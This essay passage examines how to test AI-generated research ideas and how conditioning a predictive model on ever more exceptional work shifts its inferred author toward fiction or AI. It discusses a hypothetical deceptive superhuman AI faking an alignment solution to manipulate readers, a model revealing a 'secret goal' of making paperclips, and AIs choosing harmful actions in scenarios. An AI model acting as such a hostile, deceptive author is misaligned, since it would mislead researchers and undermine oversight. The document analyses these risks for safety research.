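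The study used a 2024 model and covered only new ways of prompting language models, so it doesn't show that the scores of current models' ideas would fall as much after execution. But expert ratings of an idea were poor predictors of its scores after execution. The correlation between the two was mostly weak, and it was moderately negative for the AI ideas' excitement scores.

### Testing a model against papers that came later

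A cheaper approach is a *backtest*, which takes a date in the past, gives a model only the literature from before it, and compares the model's ideas with what researchers did next. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, set the date at June 2023. Llama-3.3-70B wrote 100 ideas with the help of a search tool restricted to earlier papers, and 100 more from just the name of a topic. A program then compared each idea with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. A paper counted as a match if its text was similar enough, and an idea's score was that of its best match:

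score of a paper = 0.6 × citations + 0.4 × (1 if a leading conference published it, otherwise 0).

The formula scales citations so that the most-cited paper gets a 1. Ideas with no match score zero.

The ideas written with search averaged 0.297, and the others 0.119. Another language model rated the two groups about the same (7.44 and 7.40 out of ten). Among the ideas written with search, those it rated more novel tended to do worse in the backtest (correlation −0.29). It gave 8.0 to a proposal for a game-theoretic framework for AI alignment that matched nothing. Jiang concludes that language models give higher ratings to proposals that sound novel, and warns that training a model to score well with such a judge could produce impressive but empty ideas.

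One weakness of the backtest is that its score depends heavily on whether a similar paper got into a leading conference. Any such paper receives 0.4 before citations are counted, and the median score of the ideas written with search was 0.403. Another weakness is that an idea may match a later paper because both cover the same narrow topic, even if the idea lacks the insight that made the paper work.

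A more basic problem is leakage, because the model may have been trained on some of the work it is supposed to predict. Llama-3.3-70B's training data run until December 2023, six months after the cutoff date, so they could include papers from the first six months of the test period. Jiang calls this gap a safety margin, but a safety margin would require the training data to end before the test period starts. Leakage doesn't easily explain the difference between the two sets of ideas, since both came from the same model, but it makes the matches unreliable as evidence that the model can predict future research. Starting the test period in January 2024 would remove the overlap and leave two years of papers.

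Leakage is even harder to avoid in a test of elite taste. A model asked what Mitchison should do after failing to identify the components of centrosomes has probably read about his discovery. A clean test would need a model trained only on text from before 1984, and there may not be enough such text to train a capable one. The choice of researcher can also leak information. People know whom to call exceptional because they have seen how the work turned out, so the prompt itself reveals something about later results. The papers that could test a model trained in late 2026, on the other hand, do not exist yet.

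A backtest can measure whether a model anticipates work that other people went on to do and value. A good direction that everyone neglected scores zero, the same as a bad one. Jiang accepts that this biases the test toward conformity. The bias is serious when testing for elite taste, because an obvious next step that twenty groups took will score better than a choice only one person in the field would have made.

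### Rewriting, executing and training a judge

Rewriting proposals in the same neutral style tests whether judges are responding to the prose. A study could also swap the styles, presenting a great researcher's choice of problem in ordinary language and an ordinary choice in the great researcher's language. If judges then prefer the ordinary choice, they were rewarding style. If they still prefer the great researcher's choice, something in the content persuaded them, though it may not be what makes the choice good.

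Rewriting proposals doesn't make the judges any better. In a side experiment, Baig and colleagues compared rewritten human proposals with AI proposals in a similar style, and each side won about half the time. But the judges agreed with one another only about half the time, so they might have produced the same result even if one side had been much better. Baig and colleagues also worried that forcing proposals into one style limits which ideas fit. An odd detail that a rewriter cuts as clutter may be the reason the researcher chose the problem.

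Carrying out a sample of proposals can expose methods that don't work and plans that nobody has the resources to carry out. The sample should be random, because picking the most impressive proposals would reintroduce the judges' bias. At the 103 hours per project in Si and colleagues' study, 170 pairs of projects would take about 35,000 hours, or more than 17 years of full-time work. AI agents could greatly reduce the human hours needed, but an agent that gives up too early, as Kirgis and colleagues' agents did, would make a good direction look bad. A project of a few months also can't show whether a question will matter in ten years. It would have revealed Mitchison's failure with centrosomes, but not what the same line of work led to.

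Si and colleagues suggest training models on past results to predict how well an idea will work, then using them to filter ideas or to reward a model that writes them. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a system of this kind, which outperformed researchers at predicting which of two methods would perform better. Such a system can reject many methods that are likely to fail, and unlike the judgments of an expert panel, its predictions don't have to reflect the field's current opinions.

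However, such a judge learns mostly from ordinary research. Wen and colleagues trained on 6,000 pairs, or up to 12,000 methods. If one method in 1,000 were exceptional, the training data would contain at most about 12 of them. The judge could be accurate on nearly all the others with almost no chance to learn what sets those 12 apart. The training data also covers only research that somebody decided to do, so the judge has no evidence of how the directions that everyone rejected would have turned out.

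## Why asking for better work makes a real human author less likely

Even a perfect judge can only choose among the proposals a model writes, so a user who wants better proposals will be tempted to describe a more impressive author. But very few real people could have written the notes of a researcher who has never chosen a bad problem. The more impressive the description, the more likely the text came from another source, such as a novel, a hoax or an AI system. *Author drift* is this shift of the predicted author away from a real human researcher as the user asks for rarer work.

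### How rival explanations take over

Hubinger and colleagues argue that the problem arises because the predictor must weigh the different ways a prompt could have come about. For a good but ordinary research proposal, the obvious explanation is that a researcher wrote it. As the standard rises, fewer researchers could have met it, so this explanation becomes less likely. The probability of other explanations, such as fiction, falls less because a novelist can invent a great discovery as easily as a small one. Eventually, an explanation that was very unlikely at the start becomes more likely than a researcher having written the proposal.

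In terms of odds,

odds that the author is human = (H × h) / (R × r).

Here H is the weight of human authors before the prompt mentions any standard, and h is the chance that a document by one of them meets the standard. R and r are the same quantities for all the rivals together. In the following illustration, H is 0.9, and R × r stays at 0.0002 however high the standard is:

| Chance that a human author meets the standard | H × h | R × r | Probability that the author is human |
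|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.009 | 0.0002 | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00009 | 0.0002 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0000009 | 0.0002 | 0.4% |

The author is equally likely to be human or not when about one human document in 4,500 meets the standard. A user could easily miss the change, because at one in 1,000 there is still an 82% chance that the author is human, and the text may carry the same researcher's name throughout.

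The argument depends less on the invented numbers than on the assumption that the rivals' chance stays constant. If their chance fell as fast as the human researcher's, the odds would never change. Whether it falls depends on what the prompt contains. A novelist or a fraud can easily claim greatness, but producing great work is at least as hard for them as for a researcher. Of the rivals, only a very capable AI could produce it easily.

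### Fiction, fraud and prompts

Most of the rivals do no harm beyond wasting the user's time. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a page called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could be a serious prompt or an April Fools' joke. Similarly, a text about a researcher whose last eight projects each founded a new field could come from a novel, a parody, an admirer's obituary, a crank who believes it, or a fraud who made up the results. A model that predicts one of these authors will continue the text fluently, but the choice of problem will reflect the judgment of whoever invented the great researcher.

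The text could also come from a person writing a prompt, since an improbable scene is more likely to be an attempt to get a good answer from a language model than a record of real events. The model may even predict that the text is its own output, for instance when a user feeds its earlier output back to it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that any continuation would then be a correct prediction, because the text to be predicted is whatever the model writes.

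They consider disguising a prompt so well that a model can't tell it from a real document, perhaps by using a second model to reject unconvincing drafts. They doubt this can work in general, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. For example, anyone can check the factors of a very large number by multiplying them, but finding them may be practically impossible. They put more hope in models that recognize the text as a prompt and still predict what would follow if the document were real. Developers have a commercial reason to train such models, since a model that only wrote more of the user's prompt would be useless.

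Extra evidence can rule out fiction. Hubinger and colleagues suggest showing the textbook's page on several days other than 1 April, along with detailed technical reviews, news reports and digitally signed statements from researchers. For a choice of problem, the equivalent might be a referee's objections, a budget and an email from a colleague who thinks the idea is a mistake. Such mundane details are usual in real projects but rare in novels. They also do little to make a human author less likely, because they are common in human researchers' work.

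### Capable AI as a rival

Hubinger and colleagues use chess to show how progress in AI changes what good work implies about its author. In 1990, the best explanation for an exceptionally strong game was that exceptional people had played it. In 2022, the same game, if it was strong enough, would almost certainly have come from a computer.

A version of GPT-3.5 showed an early sign of the same inference in prose. Hubinger and colleagues gave it the title "The future of AI", and it wrote a bland essay that ended by crediting "an AI writer". When they put the author line before the essay, the model named the author as Sophia. The model may have inferred an AI author from its own prose, but its training as an assistant could also have led it to credit an AI.

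The existential danger that concerns them is that the model will predict the output of an AI that is both far more capable than people and hostile. This could happen even if the training data includes no text by such an AI. The model only needs to assign some probability to one existing, and asking for an achievement beyond human reach raises that probability. If someone asks for a full solution to the alignment problem within a year, the most likely explanation for such a text may be that a deceptive AI published something that looks like a solution in order to manipulate its readers.

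This leads to a limit on how unlikely a prompt can safely be. Let p₀ be the probability, according to the predictor, that a powerful AI already exists and could fake anything the prompt shows. Let h be the probability that people would produce the same text without it. If the AI would certainly produce the text, then roughly

probability of an AI author = p₀ / (p₀ + h).

Suppose the prior probability p₀ is one in 10,000. If people would produce a text with a probability of one in 100, there is a 1% chance that it came from the AI. If they would produce it with a probability of one in 10,000, the chance is 50%, and at one in a million it is 99%. A prompt that people would produce with a probability below p₀ therefore mostly leads to predictions of what the AI would write.

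Adding evidence that AI progress stopped doesn't remove the floor. Hubinger and colleagues discuss prompts in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or a few researchers carry on after a nuclear war. These events make it less likely that anyone will build a powerful AI later, but an AI that already exists could have faked the reports. It could also fake evidence against fiction. Suppose a capable AI accounts for 0.00001 of the rivals' 0.0002 at the one-in-10,000 standard in the table. The human author then has 31% of the probability, the harmless rivals 66% and the AI 3%. Adding technical reviews that accompany half of the human documents, 1% of the harmless rivals' and all of the AI's raises the human share to 79% and lowers the harmless rivals' to 3%, but it also raises the AI's to 18%.

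The floor depends on the strong assumption that the AI knows what the prompt will say and has a reason to match it. A hostile AI might well publish impressive safety research, because people would act on it. It has much less reason to write a biologist's notes on choosing between two assays. If it would write such notes only one time in 1,000, the floor is 1,000 times lower, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge. For most research problems, the more pressing alternative to a human author is an ordinary AI system that people use every day to write proposals.

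### What outstanding work implies in 2026

During 2026, AI systems solved a series of famous open problems in mathematics, so a great proof now suggests that an AI found it, much as a great chess game in 2022 suggested that an engine had chosen the moves. Suppose that in one year AI systems prove 30 famous conjectures and unaided mathematicians prove three. Given only that a text from that year contains such a proof, a predictor should assign a 91% probability to an AI having found it. For a text from 2015, it should assign almost all the probability to a person. Mathematicians also write papers about proofs that AI systems found, so the writer may still be human, but the human ceiling is supposed to apply to whoever did the thinking.

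Crediting a fictional researcher with a great theorem, to show her ability, may therefore make an AI author more likely. Hubinger and colleagues consider accepting an AI author and using only output that a computer can verify, such as a formal proof. They doubt that this would be safe, because the checker might have flaws and people might still read the output. It also wouldn't help with choosing problems, since nobody knows how to prove formally that a question is worth years of work.

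An outstanding choice of problem may still suggest a human author, if AI systems rarely make such choices. Models are worse than experienced researchers at judging proposals, and OpenAI's staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind its recent models. The link to a human author is an inference from how models perform, and no experiment has tested whether a model's predictions reflect it.

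The amount of AI writing could outweigh the difference in quality. Suppose that one in 1,000 human proposals and one in 10,000 AI proposals contain an outstanding choice. If the training data include five AI proposals for every human one, an outstanding choice has a 67% probability of coming from a human. With 20 AI proposals for each human one, the probability falls to 33%.

The inference also requires the predictor to recognise an outstanding choice. A model with mediocre taste may see little difference between a brilliant proposal and a merely ambitious one. It then has to rely on features such as tidy structure and confident generalities, which suggest an AI. A researcher's decisions, including odd ones that later worked, are therefore probably a better way to show her quality than technical feats or praise. Even that evidence will weaken if models' taste keeps improving as quickly as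 some tests suggest.

### Whether models infer authors from text

Author drift requires a model to infer something about the source of a text and to use that inference. Recent models can make such inferences. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gave models a single document, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The conference had never made the reviews or the reviewers' names public.

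Desai and colleagues also asked, separately, whether a document's prose and its ideas came from a person or an AI. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 was right about the prose 94% of the time and about the ideas 97% of the time. The hardest cases were stories that people had written in their own words from an AI's outline. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as an AI's in 98% of these, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 30% for Gemini 4 Argon. A prompt that makes an AI's ideas read as if a person wrote them may therefore fool some models but not others.

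Well-known writers are much easier to identify, as in janus's test with gpt-4-base. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writers of 92% of stories by authors it said it knew well, but under 2% of texts by people it said it did not know. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 unpublished words. When given messages by a friend who publishes little, it wrongly named other members of the same online chat group, including Piper. Prompts about a little-known researcher could fail in the same way, with the model instead predicting a more famous colleague who writes similarly.

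Piper reports that the explanations given with correct answers were often nonsense. So asking a model whom it is predicting, and why, may be a poor check on author drift, even if the name is right.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that models neatly calculate how likely each possible author is. Laubrock tested six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions on German texts. Simple classifiers could use the models' internal states to separate human texts from AI ones. The models' own answers did much worse, and often rated the human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. On average, post-training made the answers less sensitive to the difference.

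Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts came from an AI, which should have changed their answers by a known amount. The base models adjusted too little, and most of the post-trained models adjusted too much. If a model made only half the correct adjustment on a logarithmic scale, author drift would be slower. In the worked example, raising the standard from one in 100 to one in a million should reduce the odds of a human author 10,000-fold. Half the adjustment would reduce them only 100-fold, leaving the human author a 31% share instead of 0.4%. A post-trained model that adjusts too much could drift sooner than the formula predicts.

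The poor answers in these experiments don't necessarily conflict with the good ones that Desai and colleagues report. Desai's documents averaged about 750 words, while one of Laubrock's sets consisted of chat messages cut to 25 words. Desai's best models are also newer and much more capable. Both studies asked the models about authorship, but a model could answer badly and still continue the text as its real author would, because its internal state contains the information. Neither study measured how a continuation changes as the requested work becomes rarer, which would test author drift directly.

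Other work shows that information about the author or character does affect what a model writes. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a model to use archaic bird names also led it to write that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. The training examples contained only bird names, so the model had apparently inferred what kind of speaker would use them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that internal patterns corresponding to character traits form within the first 0.22% of one model's pretraining and can still steer its behaviour after post-training. The study covers only four traits, and we don't know whether models represent research taste in the same way.

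The evidence makes some author drift likely, but there is little reason to trust exact percentages, because the formula describes an ideal predictor. A real model may give too little weight to one cue and too much to another.

### Whether a predicted AI author would be hostile

Even if the model predicts an AI author, that AI need not be hostile. Nearly all the AI writing in recent training data comes from ordinary assistants, and models can recognize their styles well. Desai and colleagues had models from 11 companies write stories and articles, and Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. When a proposal reads like a familiar assistant's work, a good predictor will probably continue it as that assistant would. The user then doesn't get the exceptional researcher's taste, but faces no unusual danger.

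This reply works less well for a task that no existing assistant can do. The model then has to predict an AI that isn't in its training data, and infer that AI's aims from the writing about AI that is, much of which is fiction or warnings. When Marks and colleagues started a response by Claude Opus 4 with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". That goal comes from a well-known thought experiment about a dangerous AI, and the model's training as an assistant probably never rewarded it.

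Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how much such reading matters by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They changed only the text about AI. The models then chose between a safe and a harmful action in thousands of scenarios, after a prompt that told them they were an AI assistant. Some of the questions had matching documents in the added text and others did not:

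| Text about AI in the training data | Harmful choices, questions with matching documents | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories and articles about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories and articles about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

These figures are closely relevant to the argument because the base models were predicting what an AI assistant would do. They suggest that a predicted AI author is not inherently hostile and that its character depends heavily on the training text. The added documents made up only about 1% of the data. After post-training, models trained on good examples still made harmful choices less often than the ordinary model, 9% of the time compared with 34%, when both had instructions to behave well. But these were small models answering two-option questions, and a more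 capable model asked to predict a superhuman AI might not copy the well-behaved assistants in its training data.

Tice and colleagues found that adding such documents lowered scores on general ability tests by at most four percentage points, and that adding them only in the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit. The method makes a mistake about the author less dangerous, but it doesn't keep the author human or improve her choice of problem.

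As a related precaution, Hubinger and colleagues suggest writing a prompt in which any AI that exists was built with a method people consider safe, for example by stating that all the leading companies have adopted it. Users would have to know which method is safe, and if the predictor gives that method a high probability of failing, it will predict as though the statement were mistaken or deceptive. More generally, Hubinger and colleagues worry that conditioning might be safe only in a world that was already going to be safe. If the predictor rates hostile AI as likely, prompts about the future will tend to yield predictions that involve it, and if not, people have less need for conditioning.

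### Asking for likelier work

The easiest remedy is to describe work that a person is likely to have produced, which also follows from the advice to ask for no more than the model can deliver. In the worked example, to keep the probability of a human author at 95%, the prompt can describe work found in about one human document in 240. To keep it at 99%, the work can be no rarer than about one in 45. If these fractions describe researchers' taste, and taste follows the AI Futures Project's scale, the higher standard corresponds to about 3.0 times the median researcher's taste and the lower one to about 2.3 times, so requiring 99% would give up about a quarter of the taste. A standard of one in a million would correspond to roughly 7.5 times the median, but the model would almost certainly be predicting someone or something else.

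These figures come from an invented weight for the rivals, but comparing them shows that the last steps toward extreme rarity add most of the risk.

A user can also make a human author more likely without lowering the standard, by explaining how the researcher did so well. Someone who spent a year trying 12 small projects and kept the best one is more plausible than someone who saw the answer immediately. The prompt can include the failed attempts and an ordinary amount of luck. But each added event has to be common among such researchers, or the whole story becomes less likely.

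### Old dates and models trained on old text

An old date on a document makes an AI author less likely, but a model trained on recent text also has information about later events. If a proposal dated 2015 anticipates a discovery from 2024, it is more likely to be a forgery than a correct prediction. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model may treat any account of the past that contradicts its training data as fiction or as evidence of tampering.

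The date itself seems to have little influence on the strongest models. Desai and colleagues replaced every year in 190 documents with 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each changed at most four of their 190 verdicts about the prose and at most four about the ideas, no more than when they were asked the same question twice. But dates can mislead a model in particular cases. When an AI had rewritten a person's work, Claude Opus 5.5 was right about the prose 80% of the time, but only 35% of the time when it argued that the text was too old for an AI to have written, though those texts may have been harder to judge anyway. An old date is therefore worth including when everything else in the prompt fits it, but it can't make up for work that looks like an AI's.

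Training a model only on old text is a more thorough version of the same idea. Hubinger and colleagues explain that the floor is then set by the chance that a powerful AI existed when the data ended. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained the largest such model as of early 2026, talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models are thought to have.

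Talkie did worse on average than a model of the same design trained with the same amount of computing on modern web text. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 closed only about half the gap. Much of the rest may come from poor scans. In controlled tests, old books transcribed by conventional software were only 30% as useful for training as the same books transcribed by people, and simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%.

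Keeping later text out was also difficult. Talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany because some modern documents were misdated and some old books had modern introductions. A little leakage of this kind hardly matters for author drift, since historical facts don't suggest that an AI wrote the text. The larger drawback is that a researcher from 1930 can't choose among the research problems of 2026. A user could explain the intervening science in the prompt, but that would take a lot of modern text, which a model with a 1930 cutoff hasn't learned to process.

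A training cutoff doesn't have to go back that far to avoid capable AI. One around 2020 would keep most of modern science and exclude nearly all writing by chat assistants. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a language model trained on old Polish text, lists a series of English models with a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that the phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, an older collection of training text. The phrase is rare in the more recent collection Dolma and very common in the examples that developers use for post-training.

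A model with a 2020 cutoff would still have been trained on writing about imaginary AI, but not on the last six years of research. That gap would be minor in a slow-moving field but serious in machine learning. Prompts describing recent results would also require the model to predict unfamiliar material. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares models' prediction errors on text from before and after their cutoffs. Error on the later text was 41% higher for Talkie and 42% higher for Llama-3.1-8B, which has a 2023 cutoff. Recent models have the same problem, but their error is lower to begin with and less research postdates their cutoffs.

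### Labelling sources and removing AI text

If the training data had source and date labels, a user could name a trusted journal directly in the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues propose inserting the labels at random points in the text and never knowingly mislabelling a training document. A user could still attach an invented label to a prompt, because the model learns only from training how reliable labels are.

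If labels are placed at random points in the training text, a user can end a draft prompt with the marker that opens a label and see which source and date the model fills in. Repeating this with increasingly demanding prompts would show roughly where the predicted source changes from a journal to a novel or a collection of prompts. This might be more reliable than asking an assistant to identify the author, because filling in a label is an ordinary prediction. However, a developer has to add the labels before training, and a journal's name no longer guarantees a human author, since researchers increasingly use AI to write papers and reviews.

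Developers could instead remove AI writing from the training data. Hubinger and colleagues hope that a model trained on text about AI, but not on text written by AI, would learn that AI wrote none of the documents it has to predict. Detectors are now good enough to remove most AI prose. Desai and colleagues report that Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human documents. If AI wrote 20% of a billion documents, removing 97% of those would leave six million AI documents, or 0.7% of the remaining data.

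Six million documents are still enough to teach a model that some of its data come from AI, and they might include the AI-written documents that most resemble excellent human work. Desai and colleagues give a price of $27 per 1,000 documents for GPT-6.1 Sol, so checking a billion would cost about $27 million. A developer would also lose text that is useful for other purposes.

Ideas are harder to filter than prose. *IdeaLens* (2026) introduces a detector for AI ideas and tests it on 50 stories that people wrote themselves from an AI's outline. The detector caught 68% of them, while Pangram 4, a leading detector of AI prose, flagged 8%. This is the important case for problem selection, because researchers can take their questions from an AI and write the proposals themselves. Hubinger and colleagues raise an extreme version of the same objection, in which a hostile AI persuades people to write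 what it wants.

### Separate runs

Long projects cause author drift even if every step is modest, because the steps' probabilities multiply. If the great researcher again makes a brilliant choice one time in ten, and the rivals' combined weight stays at 0.0002, a prompt that shows one brilliant choice has a 99.8% probability of having a human author. If a single prompt shows five in a row, that probability falls to about 4%. If the five choices are spread across five separate prompts, the probability that all five prompts have a human author is about 99%.

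Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend many separate runs, with no run using another's output as input. They add that a majority vote among similar runs could reduce the influence of an occasional AI author, as long as merely generating its text does no harm.

However, separate runs can't follow a surprising result through three changes of direction, which is where an exceptional researcher may be most valuable. A team could avoid this problem by carrying out each step before asking for the next. The next prompt would then contain a true history, with real results and an ordinary pace. But if the earlier choices were very good, the model might still correctly infer that an AI had made them.
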